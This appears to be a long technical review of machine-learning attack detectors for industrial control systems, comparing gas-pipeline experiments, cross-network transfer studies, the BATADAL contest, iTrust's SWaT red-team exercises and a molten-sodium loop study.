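When denial-of-service, state-command and parameter-command attacks were withheld from training, the forest's and the LSTM's scores on them fell from above 90 percent to below 30. Their scores fell less on false pressure readings and reconnaissance, by between 16 and 52 percentage points.

The SVM's recall on unfamiliar state commands, parameter commands and denial of service was 8 to 20 points higher than that of the other two detectors, but it caught only 54.1 percent of unfamiliar function-code attacks and 28.4 percent of unfamiliar reconnaissance. Kus and colleagues suggest that a detector that fits known attacks very closely, as the forest does, is less likely to recognise other kinds.

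The paper's abstract gives detection rates of 3.2 to 14.7 percent for the attacks that were hardest to detect. The LSTM's 6.3 percent is within that range, but the forest's 2.2 percent is below it, which the paper does not explain. One of the figures may be a misprint. The text gives the largest drop in these categories as 94 points, but a drop from 97.8 to 2.2 percent is 95.6 points. A final value of 3.2 percent would fit both the abstract and the stated drop better. With either value, the forest missed at least 96 percent of the packets.

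Precision rose slightly for the forest and the SVM and fell by at most 1.6 points for the LSTM. An operator who judged these detectors by the share of their alarms that were real would not have noticed that they were missing a whole category of attacks.

### Only one attack

A detector might recognize an unfamiliar attack because it has learned how the pipeline normally behaves, or because the attack resembles one it was trained on. To distinguish between these explanations, Kus and colleagues reversed the experiment and trained each detector on normal traffic and only one category of attack.

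Two pairs of attack categories were related. An LSTM trained only on complex response injection caught 76.6 percent of naïve response injection attacks, and both categories falsify the pressure reading. Function-code attacks and reconnaissance were also related, since both use function codes that are rare or absent in normal traffic. Outside these pairs, the detectors caught few attacks from categories withheld from training.

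Training on naïve response injection accounts for most of the forest's success in the first experiment. The forest caught 55.8 percent of complex response injection attacks when it was trained on every other category, and 55.0 percent when it was trained on naïve response injection alone. The other five categories added less than one percentage point. A detector that had learned what normal operation looks like should have done well on many kinds of unfamiliar attacks, whatever examples it had been trained on.

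The results for individual attack types support the same conclusion. Three of the attacks report random pressures. Two send absurd values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly stays within normal bounds, with values such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues left the third out of training, recall on it dropped sharply for all three detectors. A rule that rejects absurd pressures is enough to catch the other two attacks, but it would accept 7.52. Generalization was better in the opposite direction: a random forest trained on only the in-range attack also caught many of the cruder forgeries. Examples of subtle attacks may therefore be more useful to a designer than examples of obvious ones.

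The parameter commands show that a test can easily overstate how novel an attack is. According to Turnipseed's list, the 12 types form six pairs. One attack in each pair sets a parameter outside its normal range, and the other sets the same parameter inside it. When researchers left out one attack, its partner usually remained in the training data, and the detectors often performed well. When Kus and colleagues removed all 12, the forest's recall collapsed. An attack's novelty therefore depends on what else is in the detector's training data, and its name is a poor guide to this.

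The detectors did learn something about normal traffic. All three flagged a reconnaissance attack that was absent from their training data. This attack sends packets to device addresses other than 4, the only address in regular use. The forest also flagged unfamiliar function codes. But a short list of permitted addresses and function codes would catch the same packets without training on attacks.

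### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one laboratory rig with a single pressure sensor, and three detectors from one publication. Kus and colleagues tried to add more detectors by requesting the code for four recent papers, but received only one reply, a refusal. They then rebuilt those detectors but could not reproduce the published scores. Their results are strong evidence about the three supervised detectors they tested, but do not show that every supervised detector would fail so badly. A plant with many related sensors gives a network more ways to detect an inconsistency than a single pipe does.

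Recall here is also measured per packet rather than per attack, and an operator may need only one alarm per attack. But packets from the same attack tend to be alike, so a detector that misses one will probably miss most of the others, and a single command can be enough to change the set point.

The test was also easier in one respect than detecting a real novel attack, because the withheld attacks came from the same laboratory, program and pipeline as the others, and the normal traffic did not change. Blind exercises, in which outsiders choose the attacks, remove more of these advantages.

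### What it means for normal-only detectors

These results provide little direct evidence about detectors trained only on normal traffic, which have no attack examples to memorise. The failure comes largely from the training data rather than the type of network, since an LSTM can also be trained on normal traffic alone.

Feng, Li and Chana took this approach in *Multi-level Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, building a database of packet patterns from traffic without anomalies. An LSTM then checks the order in which packets arrive. An unfamiliar function code should fail the database check even if nobody has ever used it in an attack. But a forged pressure of 7.52 could match a normal pattern, in which case only the LSTM might detect it, and only if the value did not fit the preceding packets.

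If an intruder changes the set point to a value the operator also uses, the command may be identical to a legitimate one. A detector trained only on normal traffic must then accept both or flag both. A supervised detector may distinguish them in a test, but possibly by using a side effect of how the researchers injected the attacks.

Normal-only detectors can catch a wider range of attacks, but they generally raise more false alarms. In Kus and colleagues' baseline, the random forest wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of normal packets. Even that rate would produce more than one false alarm a second at the wastewater plant described earlier, whose network carries about 800 packets a second. Normal-only detectors can do far worse when the plant changes, as on SWaT, where false-positive rates were about 80 percent.

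Tuning on labelled attacks can inflate the measured performance of a detector trained only on normal data, but the effect varies between detectors. Wolsing and colleagues found that the choice of settings matters a great deal for some detectors and hardly at all for others, whose settings even carried over to other plants. Detectors that are less sensitive to their settings are the safer choice for an operator who has no attacks to tune on.

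Researchers cannot easily determine from the gas-pipeline data which approach is better. *SoK* points out that the dataset has no separate period of normal operation, so researchers must cut the attacks out of the recording before training a detector on normal data alone. The remaining data may still contain after-effects of those attacks, such as unusual pressure.

### Training on one network and testing on another

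Several studies from 2026 train a detector on one computer network and test it on a different one. They use network traffic, so they do not show whether a model of one physical process works on another.

In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested three models that are not neural networks: a random forest and two simpler statistical models, logistic regression and naïve Bayes. They used two popular datasets. UNSW-NB15 represents general network traffic, and TON_IoT represents traffic from internet-connected devices, including industrial ones.

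| Accuracy | Random forest | Logistic regression | Naïve Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 only | 95.1% | 89.5% | 81.5% |
| TON_IoT only | 99.8% | 88.1% | 77.3% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on TON_IoT | 38.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% |
| Trained on TON_IoT, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 39.5% | 38.2% | 36.6% |

After the move to TON_IoT, logistic regression had an accuracy of 77.8 percent, a precision of 0.779 and a recall of 0.998. These figures imply that attacks make up about 78 percent of the test records and that the model flagged nearly every record as an attack, so its accuracy only reflects the share of attacks in the data.

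The random forest's loss of 57 to 60 points probably comes from both the change of network and the use of fewer features. Hossain and colleagues used the full feature set within each dataset, but the transfer tests used only the seven features that the datasets share, such as connection duration and the number of bytes in each direction. They did not report within-dataset scores for those seven features alone, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the change of network.

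In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) avoided this problem by using the same 16 features throughout. They trained a decision tree and three very small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 categories of attack. They then tested the models on Gotham 2025, which contains traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial SCADA testbed.

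The last row of the table below shows the scores of a detector that flags everything. If *a* is the share of attacks in the data, this detector has a precision of *a* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*a* / (1 + *a*). Attacks make up about half of the Edge-IIoTset test data, 10.6 percent of Gotham and 7.3 percent of WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

| F1 | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham 2025 | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
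| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, all four models did slightly worse than flagging everything. The decision tree caught 97.6 percent of the attacks, but it also flagged about 99 percent of the normal traffic. On Gotham, the feed-forward network and the LSTM retained a little useful information.

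Hakim and colleagues traced the failure to port numbers, which identify the service that a packet is meant for. They had expected exact port numbers to identify the dataset, so they replaced them with four broad groups. The models then relied on the groups. The decision tree's most important feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurs in 40.5 percent of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but in only 0.42 percent in Gotham and 0.09 percent in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Much as in the gas-pipeline experiment, the models had learned what attacks looked like in one recording.

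The models in this study are only 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes, and 16 coarse features give any detector little information. A larger model with richer data might transfer better, but its designers would still have to test it on another network, because the scores on Edge-IIoTset did not reveal the problem.

### Recovering some of the loss

The simplest remedy is to continue training on labelled data from the new network. Hakim and colleagues tried this with half of a Gotham sample and tested on the other half. The LSTM reached an F1 of 0.585 with 2,961 labelled samples but fell back to 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 samples, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward network gained only 0.025, and the convolutional network gained nothing. The tree had an advantage because Hakim and colleagues retrained it on the old and new data together, while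 they trained the networks on only the new data.

Even the best result recovered little more than half of the loss, and it required thousands of labelled samples, including attacks.

Domain adaptation tries to manage without labels from the new network. It transforms the data from both networks so that they resemble each other, then trains a detector on the transformed data from the old one. Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, applied it to a gas pipeline and a water tank. The method first uses PCA to reduce both datasets to the same number of dimensions. It then sorts the samples of each into clusters and measures the similarity of a gas cluster p and a water cluster q as

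S = exp(−‖m_p − m_q‖² / τ)

where m_p and m_q are the most central samples of the two clusters, and τ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each cluster in the new system is matched with the most similar one in the old system. Finally, the method learns a projection that brings matched samples close together, and trains a classifier on the old system's labels.

Wang changed both the system and the category of attack. In one of the four tasks, the detector learned from denial of service on the gas pipeline and had to detect naïve response injection on the water tank. Accuracy with adaptation was 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.29 to 0.55 for five ordinary detectors. F1 was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.02 to 0.51.

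These gains are large, but Wang gives no score for a detector trained on labelled data from the new system, so the share of the loss that adaptation recovered is unknown. The attack category names also suggest that the data came from Mississippi State. If so, the water-tank recordings belong to the older collection, since *ics data sets* lists only gas-pipeline data in the newer one. Some of the improvement could then come from that collection's unintended patterns.

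During adaptation, the method also receives unlabelled attack packets from the new system. This is realistic for an operator searching old recordings for a past intrusion. It is less realistic for a detector that has to recognise the first packets of a novel attack, because the detector has no earlier packets from that attack to align.

In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), researchers used adapters, small sets of extra weights, to move a model from TON_IoT-style traffic to UNSW-NB15, and kept the rarer attack categories out of training. But they retrained the relevant models on nearly 70,000 labelled attack records and about 41,000 normal ones from UNSW-NB15. The test therefore shows how a model handles unfamiliar attacks after being trained on many others from the new network, which is much easier than handling them at a plant with no recorded attacks.

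## Blind tests: detectors against independent attackers

In a blind test, someone other than the detector's builders designs the attacks, and the builders learn the details only afterwards. Researchers have run such tests on a simulated water network and on the operating SWaT plant.

### BATADAL: a simulated town with hidden attacks

The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) was a 2017 contest for detecting attacks on water distribution networks. Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018) describe its rules and results in a paper of the same name. The data came from a simulation of C-Town, a network based on a real, medium-sized one. C-Town has 429 pipes, seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. Every hour, the simulated SCADA system recorded 43 values, including tank levels, pressures, flows and pump states.

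The seven competing teams received a year of normal data and a second recording with seven attacks. The organisers had labelled 219 of the 492 attack hours in that second recording. The teams then ran their detectors on a third recording of about 87 days, which contained seven more attacks lasting 407 hours in total. They had to report when each attack began and ended.

Four of the seven test attacks included a cover-up. In one, the attacker made a PLC read a low tank level, so the PLC kept a valve open and the tank overflowed. The attacker also subtracted a changing offset from the level sent to the SCADA system to hide the rise from the operators. In other cases, the attacker replaced current readings with those from the same hour one or two days earlier.

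The teams had not seen these attacks, but most were of familiar types. One changed the pump settings for the same tank as two attacks in the second recording. Only the forced start of an idle pump, which occurred twice, had no counterpart in that recording. BATADAL therefore mainly tested whether detectors could find new instances of known attack types, and only to a small extent whether they could find novel types.

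### One score for speed and accuracy

The contest score S gave equal weight to speed and accuracy:

S = ½ · [1 − (1/n) Σ (delay / duration)] + ½ · (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

The sum covers all n attacks, and a missed attack counts as a delay equal to its full duration. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.25, while one that raises an alarm constantly scores 0.75. Taormina and colleagues intended this imbalance because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

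The table shows all seven entries. The F1 values follow from the published counts of correctly and wrongly flagged hours.

| Method | Attacks detected | Score S | Recall | Hours of false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 7 | 0.970 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Outlier tests, neural network and PCA | 7 | 0.949 | 0.92 | 69 | 0.88 |
| PCA | 7 | 0.927 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Recurrent neural networks | 6 | 0.894 | 0.89 | 45 | 0.89 |
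| Rules and convolutional autoencoder | 7 | 0.802 | 0.86 | 541 | 0.54 |
| Rules and statistical patterns | 7 | 0.773 | 0.33 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 3 | 0.534 | 0.40 | 195 | 0.42 |

Mashor Housh and Ziv Ohar of the University of Haifa won with the physical model. They estimated the water demand throughout the network from the SCADA readings, then simulated the flows and levels that this demand should produce. Large differences between the simulated and reported values indicated an attack. The method detected six attacks immediately and the seventh within a few hours.

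Housh and Ohar had an advantage few water companies could match, because the organisers gave every team the computer model that generated the data, though without the demand figures. Taormina and colleagues point out that demand in the contest was also unusually regular, and that a real operator has to deal with uncertainty about pipe roughness, pump performance and valve positions.

Three entries used neural networks, with very different results. The second-placed team looked for outliers in single sensors, used a small feed-forward network to find readings that did not fit their context, and used PCA to find anomalies across many sensors, so it is unclear how much the network contributed. Of the detector's 69 hours of false alarms, 39 fell between two attacks that it reported as one long attack. An operator would probably still have been dealing with the first attack during those hours.

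The recurrent networks forecast tank levels from pump flow, upstream pressure and the hour of day. They missed the last attack but had a slightly higher F1 than the second-placed entry. The convolutional autoencoder checked events flagged by a set of rules. The detector that combined the two falsely reported an attack for 541 hours, or more than 22 days out of 87. This lowered its score by only 0.08 points, because the false-positive rate accounts for a quarter of the score.

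The random forest, the only entry that Taormina and colleagues describe as a supervised classifier, came last. This agrees with the gas-pipeline experiment, although one entry is little evidence on its own.

### Running the contest again without example attacks

The organisers later published the test data with labels, so newer scores on it don't come from a blind test. *Hybrid Temporal Differential Consistency Autoencoder for Efficient and Sustainable Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a score of 0.956 for its own autoencoder and 0.959 for an earlier one, both slightly below that of the winning physical model.

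Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, came closer to the conditions of a plant with no recorded attacks. They trained every detector only on the normal year and used the same rule to set every threshold from normal data. Their own method, PIA, uses a language model to write physical checks, such as one for the pressure rise expected across a running pump, then test them on normal data and revise them. The finished detector runs without the language model.

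| Detector | F1 | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| PIA, checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.878 | 0.927 |
| PCA | 0.504 | 0.784 |
| Autoencoder | 0.478 | 0.776 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.460 | 0.698 |
| LSTM forecaster | 0.311 | 0.557 |
| Constant alarm | 0.326 | 0.750 |

By the contest's score, the ordinary autoencoder barely beat a constant alarm, and both LSTM detectors did worse. PCA had scored 0.927 in 2017 but reached only 0.784 here. The 2017 team had example attacks to help it set up its detector, though the two versions of PCA also differ in other ways.

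The neural detectors failed by missing attack activity, not by raising too many false alarms. The autoencoder's precision was 0.88, but its recall was only 0.33. Another autoencoder, in *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), had almost the same precision on BATADAL and also missed many attacks. In Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' test, most learned detectors detected the start of most attacks but stopped flagging them once the concealment took effect. In the four concealed attacks, no learned detector flagged more than 36 percent of any attack's duration, while the checks written by Opus flagged between 82 and 99 percent.

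Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each quantity normally varies. Suppose the pressure at a pumping station typically varies by 5 metres of water over a day, while two gauges on the same pipe agree to within 0.1 metres. If an attacker shifts one gauge by 1 metre, the change is small compared with the daily variation but ten times the usual disagreement between the gauges. A network that mainly learns the large daily pattern can overlook the shift. In one concealed attack, the replayed pressures at one station no longer matched the live pressures at its neighbour, which revealed the attack.

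Opus may have seen descriptions of this well-known contest in training, which would make the test less blind. But it still reached an F1 of 0.858 when the researchers renamed every signal and cut the plant description to one sentence, so prior knowledge of C-Town is unlikely to explain most of the result.

### Outside teams attack SWaT

The Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS), which iTrust organises, tests detectors on running equipment, unlike BATADAL, whose simulated sensors never wore out and whose simulated pumps never stuck. In September 2021, up to ten red teams (groups acting as attackers) from government, industry and universities in several countries took part over the internet.

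According to *AICrit*, the red teams received technical details of the testbeds and a list of targets two months beforehand. Each team had a five-hour slot. Teams earned points for an attack's physical impact and for the number of defences it got past. Seven teams carried out a total of 27 attacks on SWaT. Most attacks sent unwanted commands to valves and pumps, often in several stages of the testbed at once, and some also forged sensor readings.

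AICrit, which combines neural forecasts of sensor readings with rules about valves and pumps, detected 23 of the 27 attacks and raised no false alarms. The alarms came soon after each attack began, but *AICrit* gives no exact delays. The four misses had different causes:

- One team closed the inlet valve of the first tank, but the valve was already closed.
- Another team tried to stop the same tank from refilling once its level fell below 500 mm. Recycled water from the sixth stage kept the level above that mark, so the attack had no effect.
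- A third team forged a flow reading after taking down the historian. The detectors no longer received any plant data.
- In the remaining case, the attackers started a pump and opened the valve behind it too early. The pump and valve states were consistent with each other, so AICrit found no broken rule.

The published detection rate of 95.83 percent leaves out the first three.

| Attacks counted | Detected | Rate |
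|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 23 of 27 | 85.2% |
| Without the two that had no physical effect | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
| Also without the one during the historian failure | 23 of 24 | 95.83% |

Leaving out the two harmless attacks is reasonable for a detector that only monitors the physical process, but excluding the third is harder to justify because the attackers caused the data loss. All the detectors read from a copy of the same historian, so a single failure cut off data to them all. *AICrit* recommends spreading detectors over several data sources. Even a simple alarm for missing data would have alerted the operators to a problem.

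*AICrit* also compares the result with that of Distributed Attack Detection (DAD), an iTrust detector whose invariants experts wrote by hand from the PLC code, manuals and design documents. DAD caught and missed exactly the same attacks. AICrit's models and rules, largely learned from data, thus matched the experts' rules, although AICrit's designers also used the plant's design to decide which models to build.

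The neural networks probably contributed only a small part of this success, so the exercise is better evidence for learned rules than for neural networks. *AICrit* lists the alarm messages for 22 of the detected attacks. Only five triggered a message about an abnormal change in a sensor, the kind of alarm that the neural forecasts produce. For three of those five, AICrit also reported a broken rule, such as two pumps running together when they should not. The messages for the other 17 concerned valves and pumps, which AICrit checks mostly with its learned rules.

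The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. At least five repeat the targets and actions of an earlier attack on the list. If repeated attacks are counted only once, AICrit caught at most 18 of 19 different attacks with a physical effect and working data. In two attacks, the red team set the third tank's reported level to 1,100 mm, the same false value iTrust used in the 2015 dataset.

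### Combining learned models with invariants

iTrust expanded the exercise in 2022. iTrust (2022) reported that 28 red teams signed up and ten reached the finals, where they could attack a power testbed as well as SWaT and WADI. The main published comparison of detectors, however, uses 22 attacks on SWaT by iTrust's own red team. This makes it a weaker blind test than the one in 2021, since the attackers and the builders of the leading detector worked at the same research centre.

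That detector, called the Fusion detector, combines AICrit's learned models of sensors with DAD's handwritten invariants, and each can cover gaps in the other. For example, iTrust had no accurate formula for how ultrafiltration changes the water's acidity, so its experts could not write an invariant for it. But a network can learn to forecast the acidity after filtration from chemical readings taken beforehand. DAD's invariants describe how valves and sensors interact in the third stage, which the learned models captured poorly.

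The red team launched 18 attacks over the network. The other four involved physical access to the plant, and two of these also used network access. In one of the four, the attackers opened a drain valve on the first tank by hand. No sensor reported the valve's position, but the Fusion detector had learned how fast the water level normally falls while the outlet pump is running, and it raised an alarm when the level fell faster.

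The Fusion detector caught 19 of the 22 attacks and raised three false alarms, all while the plant was returning to normal after an attack. At least two attacks, on a pump and a valve, triggered only the invariants, so the combination caught more attacks than the learned models would have alone.

iTrust's researchers argue that the three missed attacks had no effect on the process. This is convincing for a forged tank level that was meant to read below 250 mm, since the real level was already that low. It is less convincing for an attack that was draining the fourth stage's tank. The operators stopped it before the level reached its lower mark, so no design rule had yet been broken. If an attack counts only once it breaks a design rule, a detector built from those rules will almost always appear to catch everything that counts. In the third case, the attackers changed two valves to the positions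 used for washing the reverse-osmosis membranes, at a time when no wash was due.

Four commercial products monitored the same attacks. Each detected fewer attacks than the Fusion detector and raised more false alarms. iTrust had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the vendors and did not name the products, so a plant operator cannot use the results to choose between them.

The commercial products mainly reported suspicious network activity. When the attackers forged a level reading in the third stage, one product reported abnormal traffic between a network address and a PLC, while the Fusion detector named the level meter. The meter's name is more useful to plant operators, but the network address could help a security team find the intruder's computer. The comparison favoured a detector that reads process data because the 22 attacks aimed to disrupt the physical process.

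### Days of preparation, hours of attack

These exercises tested detectors under favorable conditions. In 2021, AICrit's designers retrained it after iTrust had refilled the chemical tanks, recalibrated sensors and installed new parts. In 2022, every detector's owner received five days of recent normal data. iTrust checked for false alarms on these data and adjusted its models and thresholds where it found any. A detector in a working plant may have to run for months after its last training, while equipment wears and staff change settings.

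The 2023 rules, set out in *Briefing to IDS Teams* (Christian, 2023), allowed outside vendors at most two days to install their systems, one session to scan the network, and five days to observe normal operation between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., which gave them about 35 hours of normal data. iTrust's researchers, by contrast, had worked on SWaT for years. The vendors also received the list of evaluation attacks about two weeks before they had to submit their reports. They could not change alarms already in iTrust's log, but the list could help them decide which alarms to present as detections.

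iTrust also organises the event and assesses the detectors, including its own. iTrust's *CISS 2023* (2023) lists one of AICrit's two designers as an exercise director and the other as a detector analyst. This does not mean that the scores are wrong, and the 2021 attacks came from outside teams. But an independent assessor would make the comparison with commercial products more convincing.

The attackers had little time. Each red team had five hours in 2021, and finalists in 2025 had four hours of live access (iTrust, 2025). In hm-seclab's *CISS Finals*, a winning team describes receiving system information and recorded traffic in advance, then having three hours to explore and four to attack. Teams with so little time tend to choose actions with quick, visible effects, such as closing several valves at once. An intruder with months to prepare could change the process slowly and forge the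 related readings to match.

None of the descriptions of the 27 attacks in 2021 mentions replayed readings, which caused the neural detectors so much trouble in the 2026 rerun of BATADAL. BATADAL's attacks lasted between 24 and 110 hours, and most included concealment, but its plant was simulated. Success at SWaT is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared detector can catch sudden, unconcealed disruption on real equipment, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a patient attacker.

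The exercises were also too short to measure rare false alarms. AICrit's count of zero false alarms in 2021 represents 50 hours of monitoring if it covers all ten five-hour slots. A detector that averaged 1.4 false alarms a day would have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in that time. The three false alarms in 2022 are also hard to convert into a reliable daily rate, especially because they all followed attacks, which are rare in an ordinary plant.

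A 2024 challenge reduced the advantage detector builders get from knowing the plant. iTrust's *CI.AI Challenge 2024 Briefing Slides* (2024) describe a first round on 72 hours of recorded SWaT data, half for training and half for testing. In the live round, teams had six days to set up, then six hours to observe normal operation and six hours of evaluation the next day. This format tests how quickly a team can adapt a detector to a plant, but provides very little normal operation to learn from.

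iTrust is also moving its detectors beyond the testbed. iTrust (2025) announced that it had awarded the company Ensign InfoSecurity a contract to adapt them for water and wastewater treatment plants.

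## The sodium test loop: a simulator and a real plant compared

The exercises at SWaT used real pumps and tanks, but much research on industrial anomaly detection relies on simulators, which cost little to run and can't be damaged. A detector that does well on a simulator may do much worse on a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, examined this at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory. Blakely made the same alterations to recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real loop of molten sodium, then compared 11 detectors on both at the same false-positive rate.

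### The chemical process and the sodium loop

The simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. They modelled it on a real plant but changed some details to protect trade secrets, according to *A Non-Parametric Control Chart For High Frequency Multivariate Data* (2016). *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) lists its main units as a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which turn four reactants into two products. Of the simulator's 53 channels (recorded signals), 22 are frequent measurements such as pressure and temperature, 19 are slower analyses of chemical composition, and 12 are control settings. The standard dataset contains 20 types of equipment and process fault, but no attacks.

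Blakely does not name the sodium loop, but it is almost certainly the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which the same group used in earlier work. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes METL as a small-scale imitation of part of a sodium-cooled reactor, without a nuclear core. Electromagnetic pumps circulate molten sodium through test vessels built for temperatures up to 1,200°F (about 650°C), and a cold trap removes oxide and other impurities. The 2026 study uses 143 channels from the loop. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026), a set of slides on the same project, describes 134 days of data at 30-second intervals.

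In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) altered copies of the loop's recordings instead of attacking the loop itself. They give two reasons for this choice. They could experiment far more freely than with a live molten-sodium plant, and they knew what the same hour looked like without the attack. However, the process in a recording cannot react. If a program writes a false valve command into the recording, no controller responds and no temperature changes. Blakely notes that this could make an attack either easier or harder to detect.

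The 2025 study tested four detectors on METL data. A statistical method that looks for abrupt changes had a mean AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.636 for an LSTM and 0.580 for an autoencoder. However, in most scenarios a more severe attack was hardly easier to detect. The study set severity as a percentage of a fixed maximum, such as 2 units for a shifted temperature reading, while the 2026 study scaled each attack to the channel it altered.

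### Nine disturbances at four severities

Blakely wrote nine disturbances, each representing a type of attack, based on an analysis of how the loop's control could fail. Each disturbance specifies instruments by function. Flow oscillation, for example, needs a flow to oscillate, a pressure that should respond and a pump signal that should not. A separate file matches these functions to instruments in each process, so the same disturbance can run on both. Two of the nine could not run on the simulator because it lacks the equipment they need.

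Each disturbance has four severity tiers. To set its size, a program draws a value

x = ℓ + S·b

where ℓ is the lower end of the channel's permitted range, S is the width of that range, and b is a random number from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. The tier determines the distribution's shape. Suppose a pressure channel may range from 200 to 300 kPa and averages 255 kPa. With the shapes Blakely gives for one simulator channel, the tiers would look like this:

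| Tier | Assumed attacker | Range of the draws | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows the usual readings | 200–300 kPa | 5 kPa |
| 2 | Also understands the process | 200–300 kPa | 17 kPa |
| 3 | Is willing to go to the limits | 200–300 kPa | 37 kPa, mostly near the ends |
| 4 | Knows nothing about the plant | 150–350 kPa | 75 kPa, mostly near the ends |

Blakely reports most results for tier 2, where the draws are often far from normal but never leave the permitted range, so a limit alarm cannot respond and the plant needs a better detector. In tier 1, the draws vary only as much as the channel does in normal operation, so even a good detector will struggle. In tiers 3 and 4, readings gather at or beyond the limits, where an ordinary limit alarm might catch them.

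The limit alarm raised no false alarms, but it was weaker than this reasoning assumes. On a disturbance that forces sensors to an extreme fixed value, it flagged 67 percent of the altered samples in tier 3 and 83 percent in tier 4. Across the eight disturbances it could process, the median share flagged was zero up to tier 3 and 11 percent in tier 4. A detector that worked only on the severe tiers would therefore still catch altered samples that a limit alarm misses, although Blakely, in the slides, dismisses one that catches only tier 4 as having no operational value.

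The permitted ranges are rough. The process description gives limits for only two of the simulator's channels. The simulator's other ranges, and all those for the sodium loop, come from past readings. A tier 2 disturbance is therefore plausible judged against the recorded data, but nobody has checked that the plant could physically produce it.

### Three false alarms a day

The study compares detectors at a false-alarm budget, a false-positive rate that Blakely fixed before seeing any results. If a detector makes one decision every Δt seconds, its expected number of false alarms per day is

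false alarms per day = (86,400 / Δt) × false-positive rate

because a day has 86,400 seconds. Blakely put both recordings on a 30-second grid, which gives 2,880 decisions a day. The table adds two other intervals for comparison.

| One decision every | Decisions per day | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 29 |
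| 10 minutes | 144 | 1 a week | 1.4 |

The same percentage can therefore produce very different workloads. On SWaT, GeCo's false-positive rate of 1.3 percent was far lower than the neural detectors' rates, but at one decision per second it amounts to more than 1,100 wrongly flagged samples a day. Operators would see fewer separate alarms if many of those samples were consecutive. The number of alarms a control room can handle depends on the site. Blakely chose 0.1 percent as the main budget because three alarms a day seemed a reasonable starting point.

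Even in this study, detectors with the same false-alarm budget would not all raise the same number of false alarms. The LSTM produces a score roughly every ten minutes, about one for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would raise about one false alarm a week.

Some detectors cannot meet a tight false-positive budget. PCMCI+, one of the 11, produced only about 11 different scores for some 11,500 normal samples, so about a thousand samples share each score on average. A budget of 0.1 percent allows 11 or 12 false positives among these samples, but a small change in the threshold can add hundreds at once. Blakely left PCMCI+ out of the comparisons at fixed budgets.

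### What the detectors caught

The 11 detectors belong to four families:

- The classical family consists of PCA, Hotelling's T², an isolation forest and change-point detection. Hotelling's T² measures how far the readings are from their normal average, allowing for how they usually vary together. An isolation forest splits the data at random and looks for readings that a few splits can separate from the rest.
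- The neural family consists of an autoencoder and an LSTM that forecasts readings.
- The dependency family has two detectors that look for changes in the statistical relations between channels.
- The causal family has three, including PCMCI+, that estimate which channels influence which. One of them, NTS-NOTEARS, uses a small convolutional network, although Blakely does not count it as neural.

Each detector trained only on unaltered data from the process it monitored. The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector in each family flagged, in tier 2 and with a budget of 0.1 percent. The first number in each cell is for the simulator and the second for the sodium loop.

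| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples shifted together | – / 1.00 | – / 0.12 | – / 0.02 | – / 1.00 |
| Flow made to oscillate | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small set-point changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
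| Related channels shifted consistently | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
| Sensors stuck at an abnormal value | – / 1.00 | – / 0.10 | – / 0.02 | – / 0.00 |
| Readings made coarser and noisier | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
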